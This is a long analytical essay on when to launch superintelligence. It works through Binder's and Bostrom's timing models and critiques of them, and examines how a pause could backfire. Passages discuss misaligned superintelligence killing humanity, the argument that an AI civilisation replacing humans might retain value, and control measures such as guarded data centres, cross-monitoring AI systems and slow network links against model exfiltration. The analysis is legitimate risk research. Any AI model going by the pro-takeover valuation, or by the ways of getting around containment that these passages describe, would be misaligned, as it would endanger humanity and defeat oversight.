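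Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues for funding safety research because safe and secure superintelligence could be a "meta-solution" to all other existential threats. Without the condition that superintelligence be safe and secure, the same argument becomes a reason to build it quickly.

The premise about alignment is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can judge when a takeoff would come too early. If we don't know how risky the transition is, we also have little basis for calling it safe. They are compatible only if the alternative to superintelligence is so bad that almost any chance of success would be worth taking.

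Superintelligence might be humanity's best chance of survival over a long enough period. At Ord's figure of 9 per cent a century, humanity has a 91 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for one century, but only about a 39 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten. Someone who cares about the next thousand years should therefore prefer launching superintelligence with a 50 per cent chance of success to never launching it, if success would end the background risk. Over ten thousand years, even a launch that would probably fail is better than never launching.

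That comparison assumes that the background risk never falls, and leaves out the option of launching later. If a century of research would raise the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent, waiting would give humanity about an 82 per cent chance overall, after allowing for the dangers of that century.

Some people hope that developers will create an aligned superintelligence by luck. Yampolskiy's survey of sceptical arguments includes the suggestion that only a few of all possible AIs are malevolent, so developers may well produce a harmless one by chance. McAleese argues instead that goals people would welcome are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so an AI with a random goal would very probably be harmful. His argument is stronger because an AI can be dangerous without being malevolent.

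But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so counting possible minds doesn't show how likely alignment is. The likelihood depends on what training does to a system, and on whether good behaviour in weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Alexander Kruel, whose objection Yampolskiy reports, argued that an AI comes out of a long process of research and competition in which products that misunderstand people fail. Yampolskiy answers that a product can beat its rivals and still be bad, as most software is.

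### Narrower protectors

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the premise that humanity has no safer means of protection. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they deny that the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. They think other methods could bring many of the benefits in the meantime. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI, which works only in a particular field, can speed it up.

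AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, is a narrow AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs and vaccines. It cannot make plans or write software, so nobody needs to worry that it will overpower its makers.

Most of the alternatives that Yudkowsky and Soares list are for people who are now dying of age or disease. One is to preserve the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them, though nobody has shown that this is possible. These suggestions are relevant to people who want superintelligence as a cure, but less relevant to those who want it to protect humanity as a whole from wars and engineered plagues.

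Narrow tools could provide some of that too. Software can check orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens, and other systems can look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage. If such measures halved the risk from engineered pandemics, Ord's total would fall from about 9 per cent a century to a little over 7, and each decade of delay would carry less risk.

Some narrow AI tools are far too limited to take over the world but can still raise the background risk if the wrong people use them. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. They changed it to favor toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as suitably toxic, including known nerve agents.

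Tools may also be difficult to keep narrow. Yampolskiy thinks the boundary between a tool and a general AI is fuzzy and will shift as tools gain abilities. A system that designs vaccines is more useful if it can also read the literature, plan experiments and run a laboratory. Each addition makes sense, but together they produce something close to the general system people were trying to avoid. A rule that allowed narrow AI would have to limit a system's abilities as well as its stated purpose.

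McAleese also considers whether genetically enhanced, more intelligent humans could protect humanity. He thinks enhancement might help alignment research more than it would help the race to build AI, because AI can be built by trial and error while alignment may require foresight. But enhanced children would take decades to grow up, and he doubts they would be ready before the first superintelligence if progress is fast.

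These alternatives would struggle most with dangers that nobody has foreseen. Together with miscellaneous human-made dangers, those make up well over half of Ord's total risk excluding AI. People can build a narrow tool only for a problem they already know about, whereas a superintelligence might recognise a new danger and deal with it in time. This is the best reason to think that narrow tools can't fully replace superintelligence. It is a weaker reason to hurry, because the figure for unforeseen dangers is a guess, and misaligned superintelligence is itself a danger that people have foreseen.

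## How long waiting pays: the timing models

Waiting can make a launch safer, but it leaves people exposed to other deadly risks in the meantime. Timing models balance these effects to find the best launch date. Two of these models use almost the same mathematics but can give dates decades apart, because one is based on humanity's survival and the other on the lives of people already alive.

### Binder's model

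Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes the impersonal view in a very stark form. All that matters is whether humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence. For that to happen, humanity has to survive until the launch, and the launch has to go well:

chance of success = chance of surviving until launch × chance that the launch goes well

Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion *d*, the yearly background risk. Safety research raises the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional rise in that chance is larger than *d*. If a year of research raises the chance of a good launch from 80 to 82 per cent, the proportional gain is 2.5 per cent, so waiting that year is worthwhile unless the background risk is above 2.5 per cent.

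This becomes a simple rule if the transition risk, *p*, falls at a steady proportional rate *k*. Over a short period, *p* falls at a rate of *kp* a year, so the chance of a good launch, 1 − *p*, rises at the same rate. The proportional gain is *kp* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the best time to launch is when this has dropped to *d*:

*kp* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *d*, which gives *p* = *d* ÷ (*k* + *d*)

The rule doesn't depend on today's transition risk. A more dangerous system needs a longer wait, but humanity should launch it once its risk has fallen to the same level required of any other.

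### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts the years of life that people now alive can expect. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With an aligned superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which would give them 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent.

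The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If a successful launch added only twenty years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. The comparison also leaves out launching later, which may be better than either option.

Bostrom's timing model includes that option. It uses a yearly death rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person now alive can expect this many more years:

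(1 − e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>) ÷ *m*₀ + e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of them still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they expect to live if it does.

To find the best date, consider what someone still alive gains and loses by waiting one more year. She gains a year of ordinary life. She also gains *kp* ÷ *m*₁ years because the launch is safer. But she has a probability *m*₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost her the (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁ years she could otherwise expect. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

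1 + *kp* ÷ *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁, which gives *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

In terms of Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, *m*₀ stands for the illness, *p* for the danger of the operation, and *k* for how quickly surgeons are improving.

### One case in both models

Suppose the transition risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *k* about 0.105. Suppose also that the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, close to the average that Ord's figures imply. Under Binder's rule, humanity should launch once the transition risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Under Bostrom's, it should launch at about 19 per cent.

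| Launch date | Transition risk | Humanity's chance of success | Share of people now alive who die first | Average years left to people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | None | 700 |
| In 9 years (Bostrom's rule) | 19% | 81% | 21% | 910 |
| In 38 years (Binder's rule) | 1% | 95% | 61% | 565 |
| Never | None | 0% | All | 40 |

Each model's launch date does poorly by the other model's measure. Launching after 9 years instead of 38 lowers humanity's chance of success by about 14 percentage points. Waiting 38 years gives people alive today fewer expected years of life than launching now with a 50 per cent chance of success, because 61 per cent of them would die before they could benefit.

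The two models differ very little on AI. Using the 2.5 per cent death rate in place of Binder's *d*, his rule also gives a launch at about 19 per cent. The tiny remaining difference arises because only Bostrom counts the ordinary years people live while they wait. The gap between 9 and 38 years therefore comes almost entirely from whether the danger of waiting is taken to be individual death or human extinction.

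The same reasoning shows why a threatened government might launch sooner than humanity should. If it sees a 1 per cent chance each year that a war will destroy it, and cares only about its own survival, it should launch at a risk of about 9 per cent.

Bostrom's death rate is probably too high for the next few decades. He chose 2.5 per cent a year so that the average person would have 40 years left, but most people die in old age and few people alive today are old. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. The rate would rise as today's population aged. If it were 1 per cent at launch, his rule would mean waiting about 17 years and launching at 8 per cent risk. More realistic ages would therefore narrow the gap between the two models to about twenty years.

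### When safety stops improving

The best length of time to wait depends heavily on how quickly the transition risk falls. These figures again use an initial transition risk of 50 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Wait under Binder's rule | Risk at launch | Wait under Bostrom's rule | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 months | 50% | None | 50% |
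| 1% | 170 years | 9% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 38 years | 1% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 8 years | 0.1% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 3 years | 0.04% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When safety hardly improves, both rules favour launching at a 50 per cent risk of failure. If it doesn't improve at all, Binder's rule favours launching unless failure is certain, and Bostrom's favours launching at any risk below 97 per cent. In Binder's model, a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity, so even a tiny chance of success is better than none. Bostrom's threshold is so high because, in his model, everyone now alive will soon die anyway.

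This advice assumes that safety research has stalled permanently. Suppose instead that the transition risk is now stuck at 50 per cent, but there is some chance that a breakthrough within twenty years will cut it to 10 per cent. Waiting the twenty years improves humanity's odds of survival if the chance of a breakthrough is above about 2.5 per cent, and researchers could rarely be confident that it was lower. For waiting to be worthwhile for people now alive, the chance would have to be above about 76 per cent, because at Bostrom's death rate about two fifths of them would die during the wait.

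Binder's version of the advice also assumes that the background risk never falls. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and fell by 2 per cent of its value each year, humanity would have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence. Launching at even odds would then be reckless for anyone who counted that survival as success. In Binder's model, only an aligned superintelligence counts as success, so someone who agrees with him must believe that a human future without superintelligence, however long and safe, would be a failure.

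In the original case, where the transition risk falls by a tenth each year, the same decline in background risk would lengthen the best wait from 38 to about 47 years.

In Bostrom's model, better medicine has a similar effect. He imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then mean no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Narrow AI that helped to slow ageing would weaken his main reason for hurrying. But he thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise the death rate at first, because it could help people make weapons straight away, while new medicines would need years of trials.

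### How fast safety improves

Nobody has measured *k*. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year would cut a 50 per cent risk to 49 per cent in the first year, a relative fall of 2 per cent. If the risk kept falling by 2 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 117 years under Binder's rule, while Bostrom's rule would favour launching immediately. Two people who accept McAleese's guess and agree about every other risk could therefore still differ by more than a century on when to launch.

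A single rate also leaves out that the risk may rise as systems become more capable. A treaty that stopped companies from training larger models might prevent that rise, but safety researchers would then have only older systems to study. Automated research like Chen and colleagues' might make *k* much larger, at least for faults that people can measure.

An error about *k* does less harm if it makes the wait too long than if it makes it too short. When the transition risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, any wait between 20 and 80 years gives humanity at least a 92 per cent chance of success, and the best possible wait gives 95 per cent. Launching after nine years gives only 81 per cent. Waiting too long does little harm here because a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up slowly. If it were 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 17 years, and an 80-year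 wait would be worse than launching today.

People now alive would lose more from a long wait. Their expected years fall from about 910 after a 9-year wait to about 810 after a 20-year wait. So even which error is safer, waiting too long or not long enough, depends on whose interests count.

### Discounting and risk aversion

In Bostrom's basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care more about the near future. If they discount later years by 3 per cent annually, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. In a choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, so the paper's best-known number depends heavily on the discount rate.

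Discounting has a smaller effect on the best date. In the worked case in Bostrom's tables, it lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But it can shorten the wait if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life soon. With the same discounting, the best wait is 6.7 years if life would be twice as good and 4.1 years if ten times as good.

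People may also be unwilling to gamble their lives even when the average outcome is favourable. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He therefore raises the number of years to the power 0.74, so a life 35 times as long counts as only about 14 times as good. Adding this to the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, with a risk of about 21 per cent at launch.

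Bostrom took that power from research in health economics, but it implies that a person would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today in exchange for a 60 per cent chance of doubling her remaining life. If most people would refuse that bet, they are more cautious than the people in his model and should want to wait longer.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" stance, the view that life beyond about seventy adds little because a person has by then had a full share. Under that view, the best wait is significantly longer, because the old would gain little from an early launch that could cost the young many good years. He argues that old age is often unpleasant now because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for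 excellent health.

By contrast, Bostrom thinks a policy that favours the worst off should bring the launch forward. People who are poor, old or ill have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them wouldn't live to see a safer one.

### A short pause near the end

In Bostrom's more detailed models, developers may pause between building a system capable of superintelligence and launching it, to benefit from the "safety windfall" he expects at that stage. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 26 per cent.

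The length of that pause depends largely on the assumed schedule, in which fast progress ends after 1.3 years, so waiting longer isn't worthwhile. Pauses of exactly 1.3 and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's tables because he assumes that progress slows at those points. If the phase of 25 per cent progress lasted five years instead of one, the best pause would be at least four years. His case for some pause at this stage needs only an early burst of learning, so it is stronger than his case for a short pause, which also requires that burst to end quickly.

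Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to reach the point where superintelligence is possible as soon as they can, because he expects safety research to be slower before then. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent, and developers would normally spend ten years building the system while safety research cut that risk by 5 per cent a year. In his model, the best choice is to skip the ten years if they can, then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch would be about 26 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if they had taken the ten years and then paused for the same time.

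Someone alive today might accept ten extra percentage points of risk to avoid another decade of ordinary deaths. That trade is bad for humanity as a whole, because at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the fast route has a 74 per cent chance of success and the slow one 83 per cent.

Bostrom would let test results change the length of the pause, and he lists many ways that a pause could backfire.

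### Running a risky AI for longer

The economist Charles Jones studies a gradual version of the problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. This resembles a takeoff with no single launch date, because the danger builds up for as long as the AI runs.

The best time to stop the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In an illustrative case, the AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when people value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because the harm from a 1 per cent risk of death then equals the benefit of 10 per cent growth. If they start by valuing it at six times, and each doubling of income brings the same benefit, the planner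 might run the AI for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling instead brings half the benefit of the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk rises greatly in Jones's model if AI also lowers death rates. Extra goods soon add little to people's lives, but an extra year of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the year before. The hope of a much longer life is therefore the strongest reason for accepting a high risk in both models.

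### Whether only living people count

Future people could vastly outnumber the eight billion alive today, so counting them can greatly change the best date. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay could be best if it made an existential catastrophe less likely.

Haggstrom finds it striking that a philosopher known for that argument should now leave future people out. He accuses Bostrom of seeming to recommend speed while leaving himself able to answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also compares building superintelligence to risky surgery without that caveat, and a hurried reader could easily take the comparison as his advice.

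In the discussion under his paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, perhaps as a faction in a "moral parliament" where several theories each have some influence. A crude way to combine views is to give equal weight to humanity's chance of success and to the expected years of life of people now alive, as a share of 1,400. In the worked case, the best wait is then about 16 years, and the risk at launch is about 9 per cent. The equal weighting is arbitrary, and someone who counts all future generations equally would say it gives far too much weight to people now alive.

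Another participant in the discussion asked what the person-affecting view would have implied for earlier generations. They too were certain to die, so on that view they should have risked everything for even a slim chance of immortality. If they had taken such a gamble, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Defenders can reply that nobody in the past had a realistic chance of living for centuries, but that only explains why earlier generations were never tempted. On the person-affecting view, they would still have been right to stake everyone's future on a good enough offer.

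Bostrom answered that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in future millennia or in other countries. His critic pointed to policies on climate change and nuclear waste, in which governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on those policies than on their current citizens. That shows they give future people less weight, but not that they would accept human extinction as long as everyone now alive had a good life.

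Another participant cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues. In that research, people asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad, but they were more likely to when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

### Preferences and consent

Even people who care only about the living may reject Bostrom's measure, because they want things other than healthy years. Haggstrom imagines asking ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He doubts that they would answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent, and expects most to find the question absurd. A reader of the paper similarly noted that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

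Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who have less time left. He thinks this reason to hurry may roughly cancel out the reason to wait that comes from caring about children. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end needs separate treatment, but said it belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put aside. However, people now alive have that wish. If many of them hold it strongly, even a person-affecting analysis should count it, and the best waiting time would move towards Binder's.

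Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. When a reader complained that the comparison with surgery left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds.

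That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a doctor working out a patient's odds can ask her how much she fears the operation and what she hopes to do afterwards, whereas Bostrom has to choose those values for eight billion people who disagree.

### Killing 97 per cent of people

Bostrom notes in a footnote that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of people who die in a launch. Another commenter used this to build an alternative to the 97 per cent gamble. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they expect now, so the go/no-go calculation favours the launch, even though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

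The commenter then argued that the original gamble is worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain. If everyone faces a 97 per cent risk together, humanity will very probably end, whereas the certain killing would leave about 240 million people who could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the certain killing. The commenter concluded that anyone who finds that too horrible to accept should also reject the gamble.

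Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise under certain assumptions. It was not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and his later models add considerations that it leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technological progress to continue. He pointed out that the certain killing would leave some people with very long lives and most people dead, which matters to anyone who cares about equality.

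He is right about what the calculation was meant to show. The point about killing is weaker, because someone has to decide to launch a superintelligence, and a company that launched one knowing it would probably kill everyone would be doing more than allowing progress. Equality doesn't help much either, because it would be odd to prefer that everyone dies just because nobody would then be better off than anyone else. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

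The commenter responded that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's basic timing model favours launching when it reaches 32 per cent. Launching then gives the same expected years of life as killing 32 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live much longer. Someone can still defend a risky launch in which everyone faces the same odds, as a society might accept a dangerous vaccine during a deadly plague. But they need a reason beyond the average number of years, because killing 32 per cent of people for certain gives the same average.

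### If AI had a future of its own

In Binder's model, a failed launch ends everything valuable. Some utilitarians dispute this and argue that the usual impersonal case for delay fails. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, a misaligned AI that killed or displaced humanity might go on to build its own civilisation. If its members were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian should count their lives too. On this argument, people who would accept almost any sacrifice to delay AI are protecting the human species more than future value. The remaining reason for delay is the danger to people now alive, and those who think the risk is fairly low, perhaps below 15 per cent, may do better by hurrying. In the worked case, Bostrom's rule also favours an immediate launch at that level of risk, since its threshold is about 19 per cent.

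Opponents reply that AI may not be conscious, or may care about nothing people would recognise as valuable. Defenders accept that this is possible, but say that nobody has good evidence either way and that an AI civilisation could equally be better than a human one. They therefore want people to suspend judgement rather than assume a future without humans would be worthless.

Suppose we change Binder's model so that the future after a failed launch has a fraction *v* of the value it would have after a successful one. A failure then loses only 1 − *v* of that value, so humanity should launch when (1 − *v*) × *p* reaches *d* ÷ (*k* + *d*). In the worked case, the best wait falls from 38 years to about 31 if an AI's future would be worth half as much as a human one, and to about 16 if it would be worth nine tenths as much. Launching immediately would be best only if an AI's future would be worth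 at least 98 per cent as much.

The impersonal case for delay therefore holds even if we suspend judgement about the value of a future controlled by misaligned AI. If that future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one, its expected value is half that of the human one, and waiting about 31 years is still best. The argument for hurrying depends on the much stronger claim that a future controlled by misaligned AI would, on average, be worth almost as much as one people had chosen.

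## How a delay could itself lead to extinction

The timing models mostly treat the danger of waiting as a yearly rate that the delay itself doesn't change. But bringing about and enforcing a delay could create new dangers or prolong existing ones. Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most would do limited harm, but a few could contribute to human extinction.

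### A sudden takeoff after the pause

A pause in AI development could raise the transition risk it was meant to lower. Suppose governments stop companies from training stronger AI, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. This creates an overhang of unused computing power and know-how. When the pause ends, a company can use it all at once, and AI may advance as far in a few weeks as it otherwise would have in years. People then have no time to study the systems in between or get used to living with weaker ones. If the resulting superintelligence is misaligned, everyone may die.

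Know-how could build up quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A system that today takes a thousand times more computing to train than their proposed treaty allows would come within the limit in a little over six years.

A pause on research would slow this down. In the table, half speed means researchers take two years to make one year's usual progress.

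| Speed of research during the pause | Fall in computing needed over ten years | Time until the need falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59,000-fold | 6 years |
| Half | 240-fold | 13 years |
| A quarter | 16-fold | 25 years |
| A tenth | 3-fold | 63 years |

Limits on computing would slow research even if nobody banned the research itself, because researchers test methods by training models, and some methods help only large models. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a slowdown. In an online discussion of the plan, one participant thought about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on scale. If a pause removed all of that progress, research would continue at about a tenth of its usual speed. A pause would probably remove less, since researchers would still have the computers they already owned. Another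 participant thought tight limits on computing might gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Nobody has tested either figure in a real pause.

Governments could slow research further by restricting what researchers publish. Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on, and a similar discovery during a pause could spread just as easily. But secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety cases. And if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

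More chips could add to the overhang. Under the 2040 plan, the United States and China would hold back new methods from about 2030 but keep adding computing power. One advantage is that developers could improve AI by making models larger while keeping their reasoning in words that people can check. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to fighting a fire while building structures out of dry tinder. He calculates from the plan's figures that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

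The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes a takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the takeoff would therefore be 5², or 25, times as fast as without the extra chips, so one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the takeoff would be 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast, and would take less than a day.

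Davidson notes that a faster takeoff adds little danger if extinction was already 99 per cent likely, but can add a lot if the risk was 10 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of extinction from the transition is 10 per cent without a pause, 2 per cent after a successful pause and 40 per cent after one that collapses. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of collapse is below about 21 per cent. For a pessimist who puts those three risks at 90, 30 and 95 per cent, the threshold is about 92 per cent.

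A reply in *Plan A by AI 2040* disputes that speed is a major cause of the danger. How much people know about aligning AI when the takeoff starts may matter more, and they would know more after a delay. People and AI systems could also choose to go more slowly than the available computing power allowed. That is plausible if a pause ends by agreement, but if it ends in a race, each side has a reason to go as fast as it can.

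An overhang could also let more parties build superintelligence, which would raise the chance that one of them launches too early. McAleese expects cheap, powerful computers to bring in small organisations that can't afford safety teams and are harder for inspectors to find. In his worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the 2040 plan, describes a precaution against this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it, require chips that can't train AI, or both.

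### Less careful and secret developers

If one country halts AI development, the work may move to other countries. If a less careful developer then reaches superintelligence first, the transition may be riskier than if the careful one had continued, and it could end in extinction. Bostrom also worries that a ban with a national security exemption would move work from companies into the military. He expects this would bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. A small group might also find it easier to seize power with AI's help, which would be an existential catastrophe if the group's rule became permanent.

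However, less careful developers often learn from the leading companies' discoveries, so they may slow down too if those discoveries stop. The danger from a national ban is therefore greatest when foreign developers are close behind and can make progress on their own.

A treaty with inspections could restrain open competitors but might miss secret ones. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that giant data centres are hard to hide and inspectors could trace most other AI chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a takeoff that gave it a decisive advantage.

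That estimate depends on research going much more slowly in secret. If the secret project's methods became three times as efficient each year, it could do in about four years what would have taken all the world's AI chips when the treaty began. The plan predicts slower progress because research requires a lot of computing. But a secret project could also adopt methods others had published, including banned ones.

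A small share of the world's chips may still be a lot of computing power. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* noted that the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the computing power of a secret Chinese project was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The reader feared that this would be enough to simulate at least a million human brains. The chip estimate doesn't allow for inspectors finding some of the chips, and nobody knows how much computing power a simulated brain would need.

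### War over cheating

A government that believes its rival is cheating on a treaty may attack the rival's data centres before they can produce a superintelligence. The rival may retaliate, and the conflict may turn into a nuclear war. Such a war could kill billions but would probably leave survivors. It could still lead to extinction if it ended the treaty and both sides then rushed to build superintelligence. McAleese thinks even a war that civilisation survived could increase the danger from AI, because countries would find it harder to cooperate.

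The 2040 plan relies on the threat of attacks on data centres. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

Davidson doubts that this threat would work. A fast takeoff might be over before anyone detected it, and a country planning to cheat could prepare to defend its data centres. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, its rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The rival would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking first could therefore stop the rival from punishing the cheat.

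Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could start a war. Even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade. Governments would also be arming AI systems while still working out how to align AI.

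A race without a treaty could also lead to war. Bostrom thinks AI close to superintelligence might raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi describes one of the alternatives to the 2040 plan, in which the United States gains time by sabotaging other countries' projects. A treaty makes war more likely only if disputes about cheating are more dangerous than the rivalry it restrains.

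### More years with dangerous AI

A pause could hold AI at a level where it can't overpower humanity but can help people do enormous damage. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, vast swarms of drones and political disruption. As more people got access to such AI, someone might use it to make a pathogen that killed everyone before a superintelligence was available to help stop it. Drones and political disruption would probably do less harm, unless they led to a larger war.

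In one of his models, Bostrom doubles people's yearly death rate from the point when superintelligence becomes possible. This shortens the best pause only modestly. But if near-superintelligent AI raised the background risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause would lower humanity's chance of survival by almost 10 percentage points instead of 1.

Without a pause, people would still pass through this stage, but more quickly and with less time to build defences. A pause could also start earlier. Scher and colleagues' low limit on training runs would avoid much of this danger until more efficient methods made the limit too high.

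The 2040 plan would instead hold AI systems at about the level of the best human minds for several years so that they could work on alignment. They would run in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

But discoveries would have to leave the data centres to be useful. Alexander notes that the technology behind a cancer cure might also help someone make biological weapons or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The plan would confine AI-assisted industry to special zones that all the countries involved could monitor. This might contain the danger, but inspectors would have to recognise harmful uses of technologies nobody had seen before.

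### Pauses that prevent later ones

Several of Bostrom's examples concern politics. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Warnings can also lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. A badly written law may keep safety researchers busy with paperwork. A pause could cause a recession, which could make people more inclined to fight over limited resources.

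The campaign for a pause could do harm as well. Some supporters might turn violent, and AI companies might unite to play down the danger and push safety researchers aside. Governments that had paid little attention to AI might decide it was worth racing to build.

These effects would threaten humanity's survival mainly if they prevented a later pause that would have averted a catastrophe. We have little evidence about how likely that is. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 didn't prevent another in September, but both followed visible failures that gave its staff a clear reason to stop. Bostrom also accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research instead.

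The 2040 plan addresses the worry about recession with a forecast that the economy would roughly double every year even during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, so governments would have to share out the new wealth. If growth turned out much lower, the plan could lose public support sooner.

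### A temporary ban that becomes permanent

A temporary ban could last forever without anyone intending it to. Bostrom suggests two ways this might happen, one of which is repeated postponement. People often mind something unpleasant much more if they face it now than if they face it later. A swimmer may firmly intend to get into cold water but hesitate at the edge. A steady discount rate could explain this only if each minute of delay made her care roughly 50 per cent less about the cold.

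Officials might behave the same way. Suppose they value the benefits of a launch at 15 and its dangers at 10, so they plan to launch next year. When the date arrives, the dangers are immediate and feel twice as large, while the benefits are still in the future. They postpone the launch for a year, and a year later they postpone it again.

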